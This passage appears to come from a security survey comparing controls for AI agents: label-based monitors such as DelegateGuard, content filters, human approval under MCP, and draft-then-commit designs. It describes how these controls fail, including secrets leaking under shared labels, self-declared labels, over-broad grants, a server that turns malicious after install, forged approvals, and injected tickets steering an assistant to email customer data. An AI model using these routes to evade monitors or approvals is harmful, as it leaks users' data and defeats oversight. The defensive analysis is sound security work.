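The leaks in code review follow from a limit that the *DelegateGuard* paper proves as Proposition 1. Suppose a monitor decides whether to allow a message by looking at

- *h*, the agent that holds the grant;
- *p*, the purpose;
- *o*, the operation;
- *L*, the labels on the data;
- *s*, the destination;
- the chain of grants behind the action.

Suppose a monitor decides whether to allow a message without looking at the message's content or length. Suppose also that it allows a harmless message to a destination *s*, where outsiders can read what arrives. If a secret message replaces the harmless one and everything else stays the same, the monitor's inputs don't change, so it allows the secret message too, and outsiders can read it.

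The proof depends on the labels, because it applies only if the secret travels under the same *L* as the harmless message. In the researchers' attack tests, the agent declared its own labels and could leave one out. Under their design, the software connecting the agent to its data should assign the labels, which would prevent this. But even accurate labels don't help when one label covers both safe and secret text. For example, the same label might cover a note about a software flaw and the details an attacker needs to exploit it.

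Finer labels reduce the remaining leak. If the research assistant is allowed to use anything labeled "customer data" in replies to support tickets, it can copy one customer's messages into another's ticket. If each label names a customer, the monitor can block that reply, but the assistant could still reveal an internal note about the customer who filed the ticket.

The other remedy is to inspect the content. The filter in the table stopped every leak, but it also blocked four in five legitimate tasks because their messages contained the protected data. It only searched for a marked secret, so a better filter might block fewer of them. If a filter used a language model to judge the text, that text could manipulate the model.

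DelegateGuard also depends on the first grant in the chain. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to that grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded because the monitor was enforcing a policy that was too broad. The monitor checks only the actions that pass through it, so an operator has to block direct network connections, for example from a code sandbox.

### Human approval

When no rule can determine whether an action is legitimate, the runtime can ask a person to approve it. The tools page of Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but does not require, that someone always be able to deny a tool call. According to the NSA's guidance, many implementations ask users to approve access to an account and then individual actions, but some don't support such approvals.

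Approval can also become outdated if the server later changes. NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server gave harmless instructions when the user installed it, then switched to malicious ones after its second use. The agent then exposed WhatsApp messages that it could read through a different, trusted server.

Asking the user to approve every call is impractical when one question can trigger hundreds. SEAgent can prompt the user only for calls that match a rule, and it shows the path the information took. The user can refuse, allow the call once or always allow the pattern. The last option is convenient but risky. If an employee permanently allows the path from `query_db` to `send_email`, an attacker could exploit it with a ticket planted months later.

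Ji and colleagues didn't test how well people answer these questions, because all the rules in their experiments denied calls outright. A person who sees the attacker's address in the recipient field has a fair chance of noticing it, but that chance is probably much smaller on the fortieth routine prompt of the day. The prompt should at least show what will happen. Model Context Protocol requires clients to display in full any command that starts a server on the user's machine, and the same rule would make sense for recipients, amounts and URLs.

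### Proposing and committing a change

An operator can make approval stronger by having the agent prepare a change and giving only a separate component the credential to carry it out. In the research assistant, `send_email` could save a draft in the employee's mailbox for the employee to send. A steered agent could then write a malicious email but couldn't send it.

The component that commits the change has to use exactly the version the employee approved. Google's Agent Development Kit did not check this, so an attacker could forge an approval for different arguments. If the draft changes after approval, the employee should have to approve it again, and each approval should work only once.

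The proposal must not leak anything. For example, a draft should not load outside images, because Copilot Cowork's emails could send data out that way. A coding agent's pull request is also a proposal, since the project's owners decide whether to accept it. But on a public project, everyone can read the pull request as soon as the agent opens it.

This split works for emails, payments and database changes, which can wait. It doesn't help with a web request that has private data in its URL, because the data leaves when the fetcher sends the request. It also doesn't stop the assistant from reading customer records into its prompt.

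### How the controls compare

| Control | Who writes the policy | What legitimate work it blocks | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens under MCP's rules | The service defines the scopes; a user or administrator grants them | Tasks that need another scope, until somebody grants it | Yes, but optional |
| ScopeGate | The operator, for each tool and argument | Calls with new but legitimate values | Public code, tested with simulated payments |
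| SEAgent | The operator writes rules and labels the tools | Sensitive actions after reading untrusted or personal data | Research prototype |
| CaMeL | A model plans the steps from the user's request | Probably tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads | Research system |
| DelegateGuard | Trusted software, using the operator's templates | Data and destinations outside the grant | Research prototype |
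| Human approval | The user, one action at a time | Nothing directly, but it slows the work | Yes, in many products |

The controls already in use require the least work from the operator. The service defines the scopes, and the user decides whether to accept each approval prompt. ScopeGate, SEAgent and DelegateGuard can be much more precise, but someone has to list the payout accounts, label the tools or define the purpose of each task, and keep that information up to date. In return, the operator gets rules that a security team can read and test before an attack. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which every important action can be reliably traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated and can be challenged afterwards.

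The controls also stop different versions of the same attack. If a planted ticket leads the research assistant to email the customer list to a stranger, ScopeGate can reject the recipient. If the recipient is an approved supplier, ScopeGate allows the email, but SEAgent can block it because the assistant has just read personal data. If the assistant passes the job to a sub-agent, DelegateGuard can deny the sub-agent any right to send customer data. None of these controls stops the assistant from giving a false answer, because that requires no forbidden tool call.
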